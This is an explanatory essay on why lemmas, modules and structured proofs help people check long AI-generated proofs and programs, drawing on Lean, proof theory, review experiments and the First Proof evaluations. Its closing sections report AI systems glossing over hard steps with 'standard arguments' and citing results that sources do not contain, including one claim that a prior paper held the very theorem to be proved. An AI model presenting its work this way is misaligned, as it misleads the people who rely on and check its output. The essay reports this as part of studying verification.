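# When People Can Check AI-Generated Proofs and Programs: The Role of Lemmas and Modules

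## What does it mean to check a solution, and to understand it?

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and computer programs, some of which are longer than any one person will read. Checking such a solution means establishing that it is correct, while understanding it means seeing why it works. A person can be sure of a result without understanding it.

The shortage of checking is recent. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a field or topic but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. In their experience, the bottleneck has moved from producing results to reviewing them. This is only two people's experience, but it is consistent with a survey they cite of 637 scientists. Among respondents for whom AI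 saves time, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest of around 1960 in which he had five minutes, and no calculator, to factor 8051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. He could have tried every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 90, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The answer is 83 × 97. Someone who divided by the prime numbers in order would reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt, while checking the answer takes one multiplication, which can be done by subtracting three 83s (249) from a hundred 83s (8300) to get 8051.

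Checking an answer doesn't depend on where it came from. Pomerance observes that anyone can easily test whether d is a factor of n, so nobody needs a theorem that the method used to find d works in general. The factor could come from a lucky guess or an unreliable machine. By 1994 his own method had factored a 129-digit number, a task that one 1976 estimate put at 40 quadrillion years. A computer can check the result almost instantly by multiplying the factors.

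The multiplication doesn't show why 8051 can be factored, but the trick that Pomerance missed does. The number is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of squares a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), which here is 83 × 97. A reader who sees the squares has no more reason to believe the answer than one who only multiplies, but she can now factor 9991 in her head.

### Proof, definition and lemma

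A reader can't check most mathematical claims, such as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", by multiplying. The evidence for such a claim is a proof, a chain of steps that each follow from earlier steps, definitions, or facts already proved. A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime is a natural number that is at least 2 and has no divisors except itself and 1.

The oldest known proof that there are infinitely many primes is in Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC. The Lean community's *Elementary Number Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a modern version, which shows that for every natural number n there is a prime greater than n. It goes as follows.

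Let n! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and let p be a prime that divides n! + 1. Suppose p is no greater than n. Then p is one of the numbers multiplied to give n!, so p divides n!. Since p also divides n! + 1, it divides the difference between them, which is 1. No prime divides 1, because every prime is at least 2. So p is greater than n.

If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25, and the prime p is 5.

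In this argument, the step "Let p be a prime that divides n! + 1" assumes that such a prime exists. This follows from the lemma that every number above 1 has a prime divisor. A lemma is a statement that someone proves separately and then uses in a larger proof without repeating its proof. The proof of this lemma starts with any number above 1. If that number is prime, it is its own prime divisor. If not, it has a smaller divisor above 1, and the same reasoning applies to that divisor. The divisors keep shrinking but cannot fall below 2, so the process must stop, and it can only stop at a prime. That prime divides each earlier number, including the original.

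The proof needs the lemma because the new number is not always prime. In an example from University of Cambridge notes, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Both factors are new primes, so the theorem still holds.

Mathematicians use the lemma by citing it. The outline of Euclid's proof in the edition at Clark University cites "VII.31", a proposition from an earlier book of the *Elements*. *Number theory*, a chapter of another textbook, has "by Example 6.4.2" at the same point. A reader can check this step without reading the lemma's proof. She has to confirm that n! + 1 satisfies the lemma's condition, which it does because it is at least 2. She also has to confirm that the main proof assumes only that n! + 1 has some prime divisor, since the lemma doesn't specify which one.

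The lemma's proof can even change without affecting Euclid's argument. The Lean community's chapter proves the lemma by the shrinking argument above and mentions that a standard library instead uses a function that returns the smallest prime divisor. The chapter later reuses the lemma, citing it only by name, in a second version of the theorem about finite sets of primes.

### What a proof assistant does

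A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks them by machine. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a widely used one. Its users maintain a shared library of checked mathematics called Mathlib, and Euclid's theorem is in it. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, a page on a search site for the library, gives the statement, here broken over four lines:

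```
theorem exists_infinite_primes
    (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p,
    n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

- `theorem exists_infinite_primes` announces a theorem and gives it a name, so that other proofs can cite it.
- `(n : ℕ) :` means "let n be any natural number". The last colon marks where the assumptions end and the claim begins.
- `∃ p,` means "there is a number p such that".
- `n ≤ p ∧ Prime p` means "p is at least n, and p is prime".

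`Prime` is defined elsewhere in the library. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Defs* shows the definition, which matches the one above. A prime is at least 2 and has no divisors but itself and 1. The formal statement consists of the statement itself and every definition it depends on.

A Lean user seldom writes out every step of a proof. Short commands start automated searches for the missing steps, and Lean assembles the result into a complete proof in a much simpler language. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks that each step of the complete proof follows. *What is the kernel?*, a page of an online guide, explains that the search procedures are complicated and may contain bugs, but a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the search, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that, for the same reason, nobody has to trust the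 reasoning of a language model that wrote a Lean proof.

People still have to trust the kernel itself. Because it is small, outsiders can write their own versions and run the same proofs through them. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one such checker, written in Lean so that its developers could prove parts of it correct. The work uncovered one soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement, and the bug was fixed.

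Lean also requires steps that human readers wouldn't need to see written out. To prove that every number above 1 has a prime divisor, the Lean community's chapter first has to prove that a natural number other than 0 and 1 is at least 2. The chapter counts such trivial facts among the most annoying to formalise. A proof that the kernel can check can therefore be much more laborious than one written for a person.

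### The same ideas in software

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, separate from the code that does it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A module is a part of a program that the rest of the program uses only through a fixed interface. The contract of a module or function is its own specification, covering what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.

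In *Infinity of primes*, Filliâtre writes Euclid's lemma almost word for word as a contract. His function `prime_factor` requires a whole number n of at least 2 and guarantees a result p that is prime and divides n. The code tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, and returns the first number that divides n. That number has to be prime, since any smaller factor of it greater than 1 would also divide n, and the loop would have found it earlier.

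This function should return 59 for 30,031, but a test confirming that would not show that it works for other inputs. The contract covers all inputs, and Why3, the verification tool that Filliâtre uses, is designed to prove that code meets such contracts. A programmer who calls the function can then rely on the contract without reading the loop, just as a reader of Euclid can rely on the lemma without reading its proof. Someone could rewrite the loop to run faster without affecting the caller, as long as the contract still held. Filliâtre's declaration of the function begins with `let lemma`, so the same text is both a program and a lemma.

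### Valid, intended, understood

We can ask separately whether every step of a solution is valid, whether the statement says what was meant, and whether a reader sees why it holds. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* stresses the difference between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. If Lean's kernel is sound, it can establish that a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question people had in mind.

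The Mathlib theorem is a mild example of why a person has to interpret a formal statement. The word "infinite" appears only in the theorem's name, which plays no part in the proof. The claim is that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n. A reader has to notice that this rules out a finite list of primes, because n could be one more than the largest prime on the list. The Lean community's version has "greater than n" where Mathlib has "at least n". The two are equivalent because the Mathlib version can be applied to n + 1, but a reader has to think for a moment to see this. Definitions matter just as much. If 1 counted as a prime, the lemma would be trivial, because 1 divides everything, and the main proof would fail at its last step, where p divides 1.

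Understanding why the theorem holds is different from confirming each line of its proof. The number n! + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to n, so all its prime divisors are greater than n. A reader who understands this can vary the construction, for instance by multiplying together a list of primes instead of all the numbers up to n, but a reader who has only confirmed each line may not be able to. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), the mathematics reporter Joseph Howlett says that AI systems tend to produce proofs in which every step makes sense and the reader believes the conclusion, "but you don't see the whole picture". He was reporting mathematicians' impressions of the systems of the time, and he also mentions an AI proof that several of them found beautiful.

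The same distinctions apply to `prime_factor`. The loop may satisfy its contract even if the customer wanted the largest prime factor, which the contract doesn't require. A programmer who has to change the loop needs to know why the first divisor it finds is prime, and she won't learn that from a verification report.

### Two tests of transparency

"Understandable" is a vague word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to make it more precise for machine-learning models, which people often call interpretable without saying what they mean. Two of the notions of transparency he distinguishes also apply well to proofs and programs.

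A model as a whole is transparent, or simulatable, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. He therefore argues that no type of model is inherently transparent. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow, but a deep one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

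A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against accepting this notion blindly, because the intuitive explanation of one part may depend on the rest of the model. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

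Euclid's proof passes both tests. A patient reader can step through all of it, including the lemma, in a few minutes, and each part can be explained in plain words. The number n! + 1 is built so that nothing from 2 to n divides it, and the lemma amounts to the fact that repeated splitting has to end at a prime. Lipton's warning has less force here than it does for the vaccination weight, because the lemma's only condition is part of its statement and the lemma therefore means the same thing in every proof.

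As a proof grows from ten lines to hundreds of pages, it loses simulatability, because nobody can step through all of it in reasonable time, however it is written. It can still be decomposable, provided that someone also checks that the parts together prove the whole. The claim at issue is therefore that a person can check a long solution when its parts have short statements, familiar concepts and independent proofs. Euclid's lemma has all three. Its statement fits on one line, so a reader can hold it in mind while using it. It mentions only primes and divisors, so she can understand it without learning anything new. Its proof doesn't rely on the theorem it supports, so she can check the two separately. But Euclid's proof is a poor test of the claim, because anyone who doubts the lemma can read the rest, and the claim matters for solutions where that is no longer possible.

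## Why do lemmas make a long proof checkable?

Some proofs are far too long to read without lemmas but fit on half a page with them. For example, suppose a property P of whole numbers holds for 0, written P(0), and that whenever it holds for a number x, it also holds for x + 1, written "P(x) implies P(x + 1)". The task is to prove P(2^20), where 2^20 is 1,048,576, without mathematical induction, which would prove P for every whole number at once.

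The direct proof applies the second assumption to 0, which gives P(1), then to 1, which gives P(2), and so on, for a total of 1,048,576 applications. A reader who checked one every second without stopping would need about twelve days.

Lemmas that take longer steps avoid this. Let L_k be the statement "for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2^k)". The second assumption is L_0, and each later lemma follows from the one before it:

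1. Assume P(x).
2. L_k, applied to x, gives P(x + 2^k).
3. L_k, applied to x + 2^k, gives P(x + 2^k + 2^k), and that number is x + 2^(k+1).

These steps prove L_(k+1) by applying L_k twice. Once L_1 to L_20 are proved this way, applying L_20 once at 0 gives P(2^20). The whole proof contains 41 applications. Adding a twenty-first lemma would take two more applications and double the number reached, to 2^21.

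The lemmas shorten the check only because each one is stated for every x. If L_1 covered only the step from 0 to 2, nobody could use it again to get from 2 to 4. The reader must also avoid rereading a lemma's proof once she has checked it. If she reread the proof of L_19 both times L_20 uses it, and did the same for every earlier lemma, she would be back to checking a million steps.

A reader is also less likely to make a mistake when checking a shorter proof. Suppose a careful reader makes one mistake in every million steps. She has about a 65% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the direct proof, and less than a 0.01% chance in the proof with lemmas. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, discusses this fragility more generally. Philosophers commonly hold that a proof is correct if it corresponds to a formal derivation, but such derivations are so complex and fragile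 that it is hard to see how mathematicians could reliably meet the standard. He answers that mathematicians have ways of keeping long arguments manageable. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that these observations fit the views of the formal standard's critics at least as well. These practices are valuable whichever view of correctness is right.

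### Proofs without lemmas

First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for every" and "there is". It has a rule, called cut, for using a lemma. If A follows from some assumptions, and C follows from A together with other assumptions, then C follows from all the assumptions combined. The lemma, A, does not appear in the result. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that this rule is unnecessary, because a mechanical procedure called cut elimination turns any proof in his calculus into a proof of the same conclusion without cuts.

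*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a version of the argument. The procedure replaces a lemma with lemmas about its parts. Suppose the lemma is "B implies D". Its proof derives D from B, and the main proof uses the lemma by proving B and then continuing from D. We can therefore join the proof of B to the derivation of D, and then to the rest of the main proof. The new lemmas, B and D, are each simpler than "B implies D", so the process eventually ends. For a lemma that begins "for every x", the procedure substitutes the particular value that the main proof needs. When applied to L_20, it makes two copies of the proof of L_19, then four of L_18, and eventually produces the million-step proof.

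A proof without cuts contains only pieces of the statement it proves, with particular values filled in. In principle, then, a proof in first-order logic never needs an intermediate idea from outside the statement. But Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed between 1979 and 1982 that removing cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* describes Orevkov's series of formulas, whose proofs with cuts grow only in proportion to their position in the series. It also stresses that a cleverer procedure for eliminating cuts wouldn't avoid this growth. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states the result in its usual form, that no "elementary" function bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proofs. Elementary functions can stack exponentials only to a fixed height.

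The doubling example shows how such a tower can arise. Let Q(n) be the statement "for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2^n)". The second assumption gives Q(0), and the three steps above show that Q(n) implies Q(n + 1). So Q satisfies the same two assumptions as P, and twenty doubling lemmas about Q prove Q(2^20). That statement takes us from P(0) to P(2^(2^20)) in a single jump. A direct proof would need a number of steps that is 315,653 digits long. Another round of lemmas, about jumps in Q, would add another exponential.

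In *Don't eliminate cut*, Boolos (1984) gave a valid first-order inference that can be derived in a few pages using a handful of lemmas. As Aryal recounts, Boolos showed that every derivation of it in a standard cut-free system is too long to write down in the physical universe, so neither a person nor a machine could check the version without lemmas.

### When a proof needs a new definition

Sometimes a short proof needs a new concept as well as earlier results. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which is that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. A computer can represent this with one true-or-false variable for each pair of pigeon and hole. Resolution, a simple method of automated proof, combines lists of alternatives, deriving "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x".

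In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Resolution can reuse any result it has already derived, but each result must be a list of alternatives about which pigeon sits in which hole, and such lists can't express enough to keep the proof short.

Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow only polynomially, roughly like a fixed power of the number of holes n, if the prover may also define new variables. His new variables describe a rearrangement that removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the place the last pigeon left. If n + 1 pigeons had separate places in n holes, then n pigeons now have separate places in n − 1 holes. Repeating this leads to two pigeons with separate places in one hole, which is impossible. The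 definition that shortens the proof also shows a reader why the principle holds.

### What makes a lemma useful to a reader

*Modularity in mathematics* (Avigad, 2017) applies the software engineer's idea of a module to lemmas and definitions, and adds that the parts of a modular system should have few dependencies between them. Avigad points out that a proof is easier to work through when the reader has to keep fewer things in mind at each stage.

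A lemma therefore helps most when its statement is much shorter than its proof. L_20 fits on one line, while its proof without lemmas has a million steps. If the statement were as long as the proof, the reader might as well read the proof. A lemma also helps more when it is used several times, because the reader has to learn its statement only once. Whether its concepts are familiar, as they were in Euclid's lemma, depends on the reader. Avigad acknowledges that what helps someone who knows differential geometry may be of little use to someone who doesn't.

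A good statement also makes its dependencies explicit. *Towards MKM in the Large* (2010) describes the practice of trying to prove every theorem from the smallest possible set of axioms, which it traces to Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one name. The aim was to let a reader see what a theorem needed and use it wherever those axioms held. *Lean Census* (2026) gives an example from Mathlib about fraction fields, which are built from a number system as the fractions are built from the whole numbers. Mathlib once relied on one particular construction. Its contributors replaced this with a property that characterises fraction fields, so that later proofs could use the property without depending on how the field was built.

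Avigad lists several benefits that people claim for modular systems, including being able to test each part separately, trace a fault to one part, and notice problems that would otherwise get lost in the detail. He argues that these benefits extend to mathematics because formal proofs are similar to programs. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it on readers.

### Lamport's structured proofs

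Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, proposes a way to divide proofs at every scale. Leslie Lamport is a computer scientist who works on algorithms in which several processes run at once. Proofs about them are usually shallow but have so many details that he couldn't be sure he had remembered to check them all. His main example comes from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. If the derivative f′ of a function is positive throughout an interval, the function increases there. In simplified form, the structured proof looks like this:

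```
1. It is enough to take a < b in the interval and show f(a) < f(b).
2. Some x between a and b has f'(x) = (f(b) - f(a)) / (b - a).
   2.1. f is differentiable from a to b.
   2.2. So f is continuous from a to b.
   2.3. The mean value theorem now gives step 2.
3. f'(x) is positive.
4. So (f(b) - f(a)) / (b - a) is positive.
5. b - a is positive, so f(a) < f(b), as step 1 requires.
```

Step 2 works like a lemma, so a reader who already accepts it can skip steps 2.1 to 2.3. Rewriting the proof in this form exposed two gaps. Spivak never explains why choosing a and b proves the result, and step 1 now does. In his first attempt, Lamport didn't mention that the mean value theorem requires a continuous function, and step 2.2 now establishes continuity. The theorem is true either way, but in both cases the reader had to supply something the proof depended on.

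Lamport recommends about four to ten steps at each level, and he restricts which steps a proof may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 may cite steps 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, 3.1, 3.2, 1 and 2, but not 2.4.1, because that step may rest on assumptions made only inside step 2. A reader therefore knows which earlier steps each step can depend on. Lamport prefers this hierarchy to stating each small subproof as a separate lemma, which would bury the interesting results in a "sea of lemmas".

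Lamport's evidence is twenty years of his own practice, not an experiment on readers. He once knew that a topology textbook's proof of a well-known theorem contained an error, but he could find it again only by writing a structured proof. A mathematician who tried the same exercise failed at first, but thought he had found the error while typing up his proof to send to Lamport. One referee of a long structured proof by Lamport found the style tedious and complained that it didn't separate trivial steps from surprising ones, while another thought it might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable. On his web page for *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport writes that the mathematicians who heard the talk were open to his ideas but still not ready to try them.

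### How far Mathlib compresses

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people find and value is the part that nested definitions and lemmas can compress. They compare this compression to the way we write numbers. Writing 8051 in single strokes takes 8051 strokes, but with symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand it takes fourteen symbols (eight thousands, five tens and a one). The doubling lemmas do the same in powers of two. Once L_1 to L_12 are available, proving P(8051) takes only ten more applications.

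They tested the idea on a version of Mathlib from October 2025, with about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other entries. For each entry, they counted the tokens (roughly the words and symbols) in its source text. They then calculated how long the entry would be with every reference replaced by its full contents, down to Lean's basic terms. The typical entry has between 50 and 120 tokens, whether it rests on a few layers of earlier entries or almost 300, but the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, would expand to about 10^104 terms.

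This is the pattern of the doubling example, where every lemma has an equally short proof and each one doubles the expanded length. But some of the evenness in proof length may come from how people write Lean code and measure its length. Mathlib's reviewers have contributors shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and a call to an automated command counts as one token however much work the command does. The pattern may also be weaker in some subjects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas is harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra.

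Aryal measured the intermediate claims inside individual proofs and found smaller reductions in length. Among about 143,000 Mathlib proofs of at least ten steps, only 17% contain any such claim, and 74% of the claims are used exactly once. A claim used once cannot shorten a proof, because its own proof could be written at the place that uses it. A few proofs resemble the doubling example. They nest hundreds of claims and would be at least 2^300 times longer without them, because each layer multiplies the length by a small factor. Most proofs would grow far less. Replacing every local lemma in the median Mathlib project with its proof would only about double the project's size.

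### Shorter is not always clearer

Most of Mathlib's intermediate claims must therefore serve some purpose other than saving space. Aryal thinks they organise the proof. His small example assumes that a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and proves that a ≤ c + 1. It first states that a ≤ c, then uses this once. This step makes the proof slightly longer than necessary, but a reader can check that a ≤ c, forget how it was proved, and go on. Lamport's structured version of Spivak's proof took up about 40% more space, but Lamport judged it easier to follow because it spelled out reasons that students would otherwise have to guess.

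Shortening a proof doesn't always make it clearer. One Mathlib proof shows that the determinant of a table of whole numbers, the Cartan matrix of E₈, is 1. Aryal measures the proof at 561,653 nodes, or elementary pieces, when every claim is expanded. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052. But an automated command produced the repetitions, so the resulting lemmas would probably be fragments of arithmetic that don't help a reader understand why the determinant is 1.

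Useful lemmas can also be hard to find. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) presents an algorithm that finds them automatically. For one family of statements whose shortest cut-free proofs (proofs without lemmas) are longer than 2^n, it constructs proofs whose length grows in proportion to n. However, the algorithm needs the long proof as its input, which would be manageable when n is 20 but which nobody could write down for Boolos's inference. People have to invent the lemmas some other way, and according to *Lean Census*, finding a good enough interface for a mathematical object can itself take new mathematics.

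Some proofs may have no good lemmas. Aksenov and colleagues also study a model in which a deduction is a string of symbols whose order matters. There are far more long strings than short descriptions, so if the number of abbreviations of each length grows only polynomially, abbreviations shorten most strings by at most a constant factor. They infer that most valid deductions cannot be compressed much, and that human mathematics is a small, unusually compressible part of mathematics. Real proofs are not arbitrary strings, so the model makes this inference plausible but does not prove it. If the inference is right, a system that accepts any valid proof could produce correct results that nobody can divide into a manageable number of reusable parts. Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should use compressibility to guide which mathematics they explore.

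## Do people find more errors when a solution is divided into parts?

A reader can miss an error in a long proof even if every lemma is easy to check. Suppose a proof has 200 lemmas, each lemma has a 2% chance of containing an error, and a reader misses 20% of errors. The chance that a given lemma contains an error she misses is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The chance that she misses at least one error in the whole proof is therefore 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%.

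A second, independent reader lowers this to about 15%, because an error now remains only if both readers miss it. But readers may tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that every available reader would miss the same 10% of the errors, and that each also misses one in nine of the others. Each reader still misses 20% overall, but extra readers now help much less.

| Number of readers | Chance that an error survives, if readers miss errors independently | The same chance, if 10% of errors escape everyone |
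|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 33% |

With these blind spots, the chance stays at about 33% however many more people read the proof.

The inputs are illustrative, and not every surviving error would ruin the theorem, since authors can repair many of them. Cutting a proof into 200 pieces leaves its errors in place, but it saves time by letting people share the work, so that ten readers could take twenty lemmas each. It also adds something to check, because each use of a lemma has to match the lemma's statement. Division makes a single reading more reliable only if it also lowers the 20% by making errors easier to notice.

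### Splitting a code change

The most direct test comes from software, where programmers usually review a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether smaller changes get better reviews. The researchers planted three defects in about 100 lines of new code for a small computer game and asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review it. One part of the code controlled one of the game's enemies, and the other reorganised a method that all the enemies use. Half the participants received both parts as a single change, and the other half received them as separate changes.

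The 14 people who reviewed the single change found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the 14 who reviewed the split change found 17. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Splitting did reduce false alarms, from six to one (p = 0.03). One reader of the single change complained that a variable was unused, though it determined how many times a loop ran. Reviews took 14 minutes on average for the single change and 13 for the split one, and splitting made no clear difference to how well people understood the code's purpose.

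The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect on the number of defects found. The result for false alarms rests on only seven comments, which one of the researchers classified. The code was short enough to review in 15 minutes, so splitting the changes could not remove much complexity. In an earlier study that di Biase and colleagues wanted to replicate, Tao and Kim (2015) found that students did better on review tasks when changes were separate.

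Both groups missed more than half of the defects, so the 20% miss rate assumed in the calculation seems too low. If a reader missed 55% of errors, the chance that at least one goes undetected in the 200-lemma proof would be about 89%.

### Proofs in levels

The best-known proposal for mathematics is Uri Leron's from 1983. Like Lamport, he wanted to write proofs in levels, with the main idea at the top and the details further down. One of his examples, related to Euclid's theorem, is a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do.

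- Level 1 supposes that there are only finitely many such primes and promises a number M that none of them divides but that has a prime factor of the same kind. That factor would be missing from the list, which is a contradiction.
- A passage between the levels explains why the most natural choices of M fail.
- Level 2 multiplies together all the primes on the list except 3, takes four times the product, adds 3, and checks that the resulting M does what level 1 promised.
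- Level 3 proves a lemma that level 2 uses, that a product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1.

Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, knew of no study showing that the format helped, though many educators recommended it. They recruited 300 advanced mathematics students from 50 leading American departments. Each student read one proof online, either in levels or in the usual order, and then answered questions without going back to it. One group read the proof about primes, and the others read a calculus proof that a certain equation has no solution except zero.

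Students who read the calculus proof in levels more often chose the better of two summaries (76% against 63%). The gain for the proof about primes was smaller and could have been due to chance (74% against 67%). The levels gave no clear advantage on any other question, such as why a claim in the proof held or how to adapt the argument to a similar theorem. Students who read the proof about primes in levels did much worse at matching it to a numerical example (63% against 91%). Fuller and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version helped here because it set out the calculation in order.

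Interviews with 18 other students help explain these results. Fourteen of them complained that the structured proofs jumped around. One had to keep going back because "by the time I got down here I forgot what 2c was". Some students found the level 1 summary useful, mostly for the calculus proof, whose methods they already knew. Two of the six students in the main interviews couldn't make sense of a summary until they had read the details below it. Fuller and colleagues therefore suspect that a summary helps mainly when its ideas are familiar. This fits the condition that lemmas should use concepts the reader knows.

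The students had almost no practice with the format, and the ordinary versions of the proofs were only about ten lines long, so there was little need for levels. Since both proofs were correct, the study also couldn't show whether levels help readers notice mistakes. Some evidence from school geometry suggests that structure can help. Secondary-school students who used an interface that organised a proof's steps around configurations in the diagram found and corrected mistakes better than students who used the standard two-column layout. But school geometry proofs are short, and a diagram gives readers a second way to notice mistakes.

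### Judging one step without the rest

In a proof with hundreds of lemmas, a reader may have to judge one part without having read the others. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step.

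Each step then went to judges who hadn't read the review and couldn't see the other steps. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, just as a proof holds only if all its lemmas do.

The results cover 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 25 of which were false. Judges who saw only the claim classified 55% of claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% when judges also saw quotations, and to 69% when the argument also had subclaims and different judges took different steps. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, mainly to keep false claims from passing. With another setting, accuracy for the divided arguments fell to 59%.

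The improvement from 55% shows that evidence helps. The effect of division is the difference between 65% and 69%, and Ought says its results don't show whether that difference is real. Ought also had no group of judges who read the whole argument, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such readers would have done better.

Nine false claims passed under one rule, eight of them because judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seem to support the claim, but it was the film's artistic treatment of history that excited the reviewer. A judge could find each subclaim plausible and still miss that they didn't establish the claim.

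Judges made other mistakes because they lacked context. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a group of activists were in high school, although the reviewer mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate. A well-stated lemma avoids this problem because it includes its conditions. Ought's task was probably harder to divide than a proof, because the evidence for a film review's meaning is spread through the whole text. But a proof can also depend on unstated assumptions.

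### First Proof

The First Proof project asks AI systems to prove results that mathematicians have needed in their own research. For the first round in February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions in *First Proof* and kept their own answers encrypted while others worked on them. Anyone could take part, and there was no formal grading.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI later wrote that it had first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community. It still thought at least five of its other proofs were likely correct. Several submissions from other participants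 also looked credible until experts examined them.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a well-hidden error in an answer to problem 7 by an AI system called Aletheia. The answer contains a proof with a fatal mistake about multiplicity, followed by another proof that relies on the first. Specialists working on this problem assume that certain groups are linear, which isn't true in general, so an AI checker that didn't know the convention might report the missing assumption as the error. To test whether their own checker could find the real mistake, the researchers isolated the invalid proof by removing the later one, and added the assumption to the text.

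The organisers found some first-round answers nearly impossible to vet, and they made the next round more formal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 experts as referees. The systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution with a mistake could still pass, as needing only minor revisions, if the referees decided that a specialist could fix the mistake so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

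Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 failed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On problem 5, about a random process, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. All four systems used AI models publicly available in May 2026, so newer models may do better. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October.

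### Where the errors were

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. In some solutions, the systems claimed that the step followed from "standard arguments". In others, they cited a paper that didn't contain the result they needed. In the most extreme case, on problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed that an earlier paper contained essentially the theorem it had to prove, and then deduced the answer from that theorem in a line or two.

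Dividing a proof into lemmas doesn't prevent this, and it can make a gap look justified. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included an instruction to structure each proof with careful lemmas, yet only five of its ten solutions passed. Its solution to problem 3 relied on two lemmas that the cited sources didn't contain. The referees noted that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would settle a version of an open conjecture. The deduction from the lemmas appeared to be correct, so a reader who checked only that deduction would have found nothing wrong.

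But lemmas did help the referees say where a proof failed. In ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 10, one referee named two lemmas that still needed correct proofs, judged the rest of the strategy coherent, and therefore recommended major revisions instead of rejection. For a solution to problem 8, the referees traced the major gaps to Lemmas 5 and 8. The referees also wanted lemmas in proofs that had none. They thought a correct proof for problem 9 would have been more readable in smaller steps, and one referee found a correct proof for problem 6 so "interleaved and unmotivated" that it was hard to check line by line.

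These reports are opinions about particular proofs. Nobody gave referees the same faulty proof with and without lemmas, and nobody knows how many errors the referees missed. The organisers already had human solutions to all ten problems, so checking these proofs was easier than checking a proof of something new.

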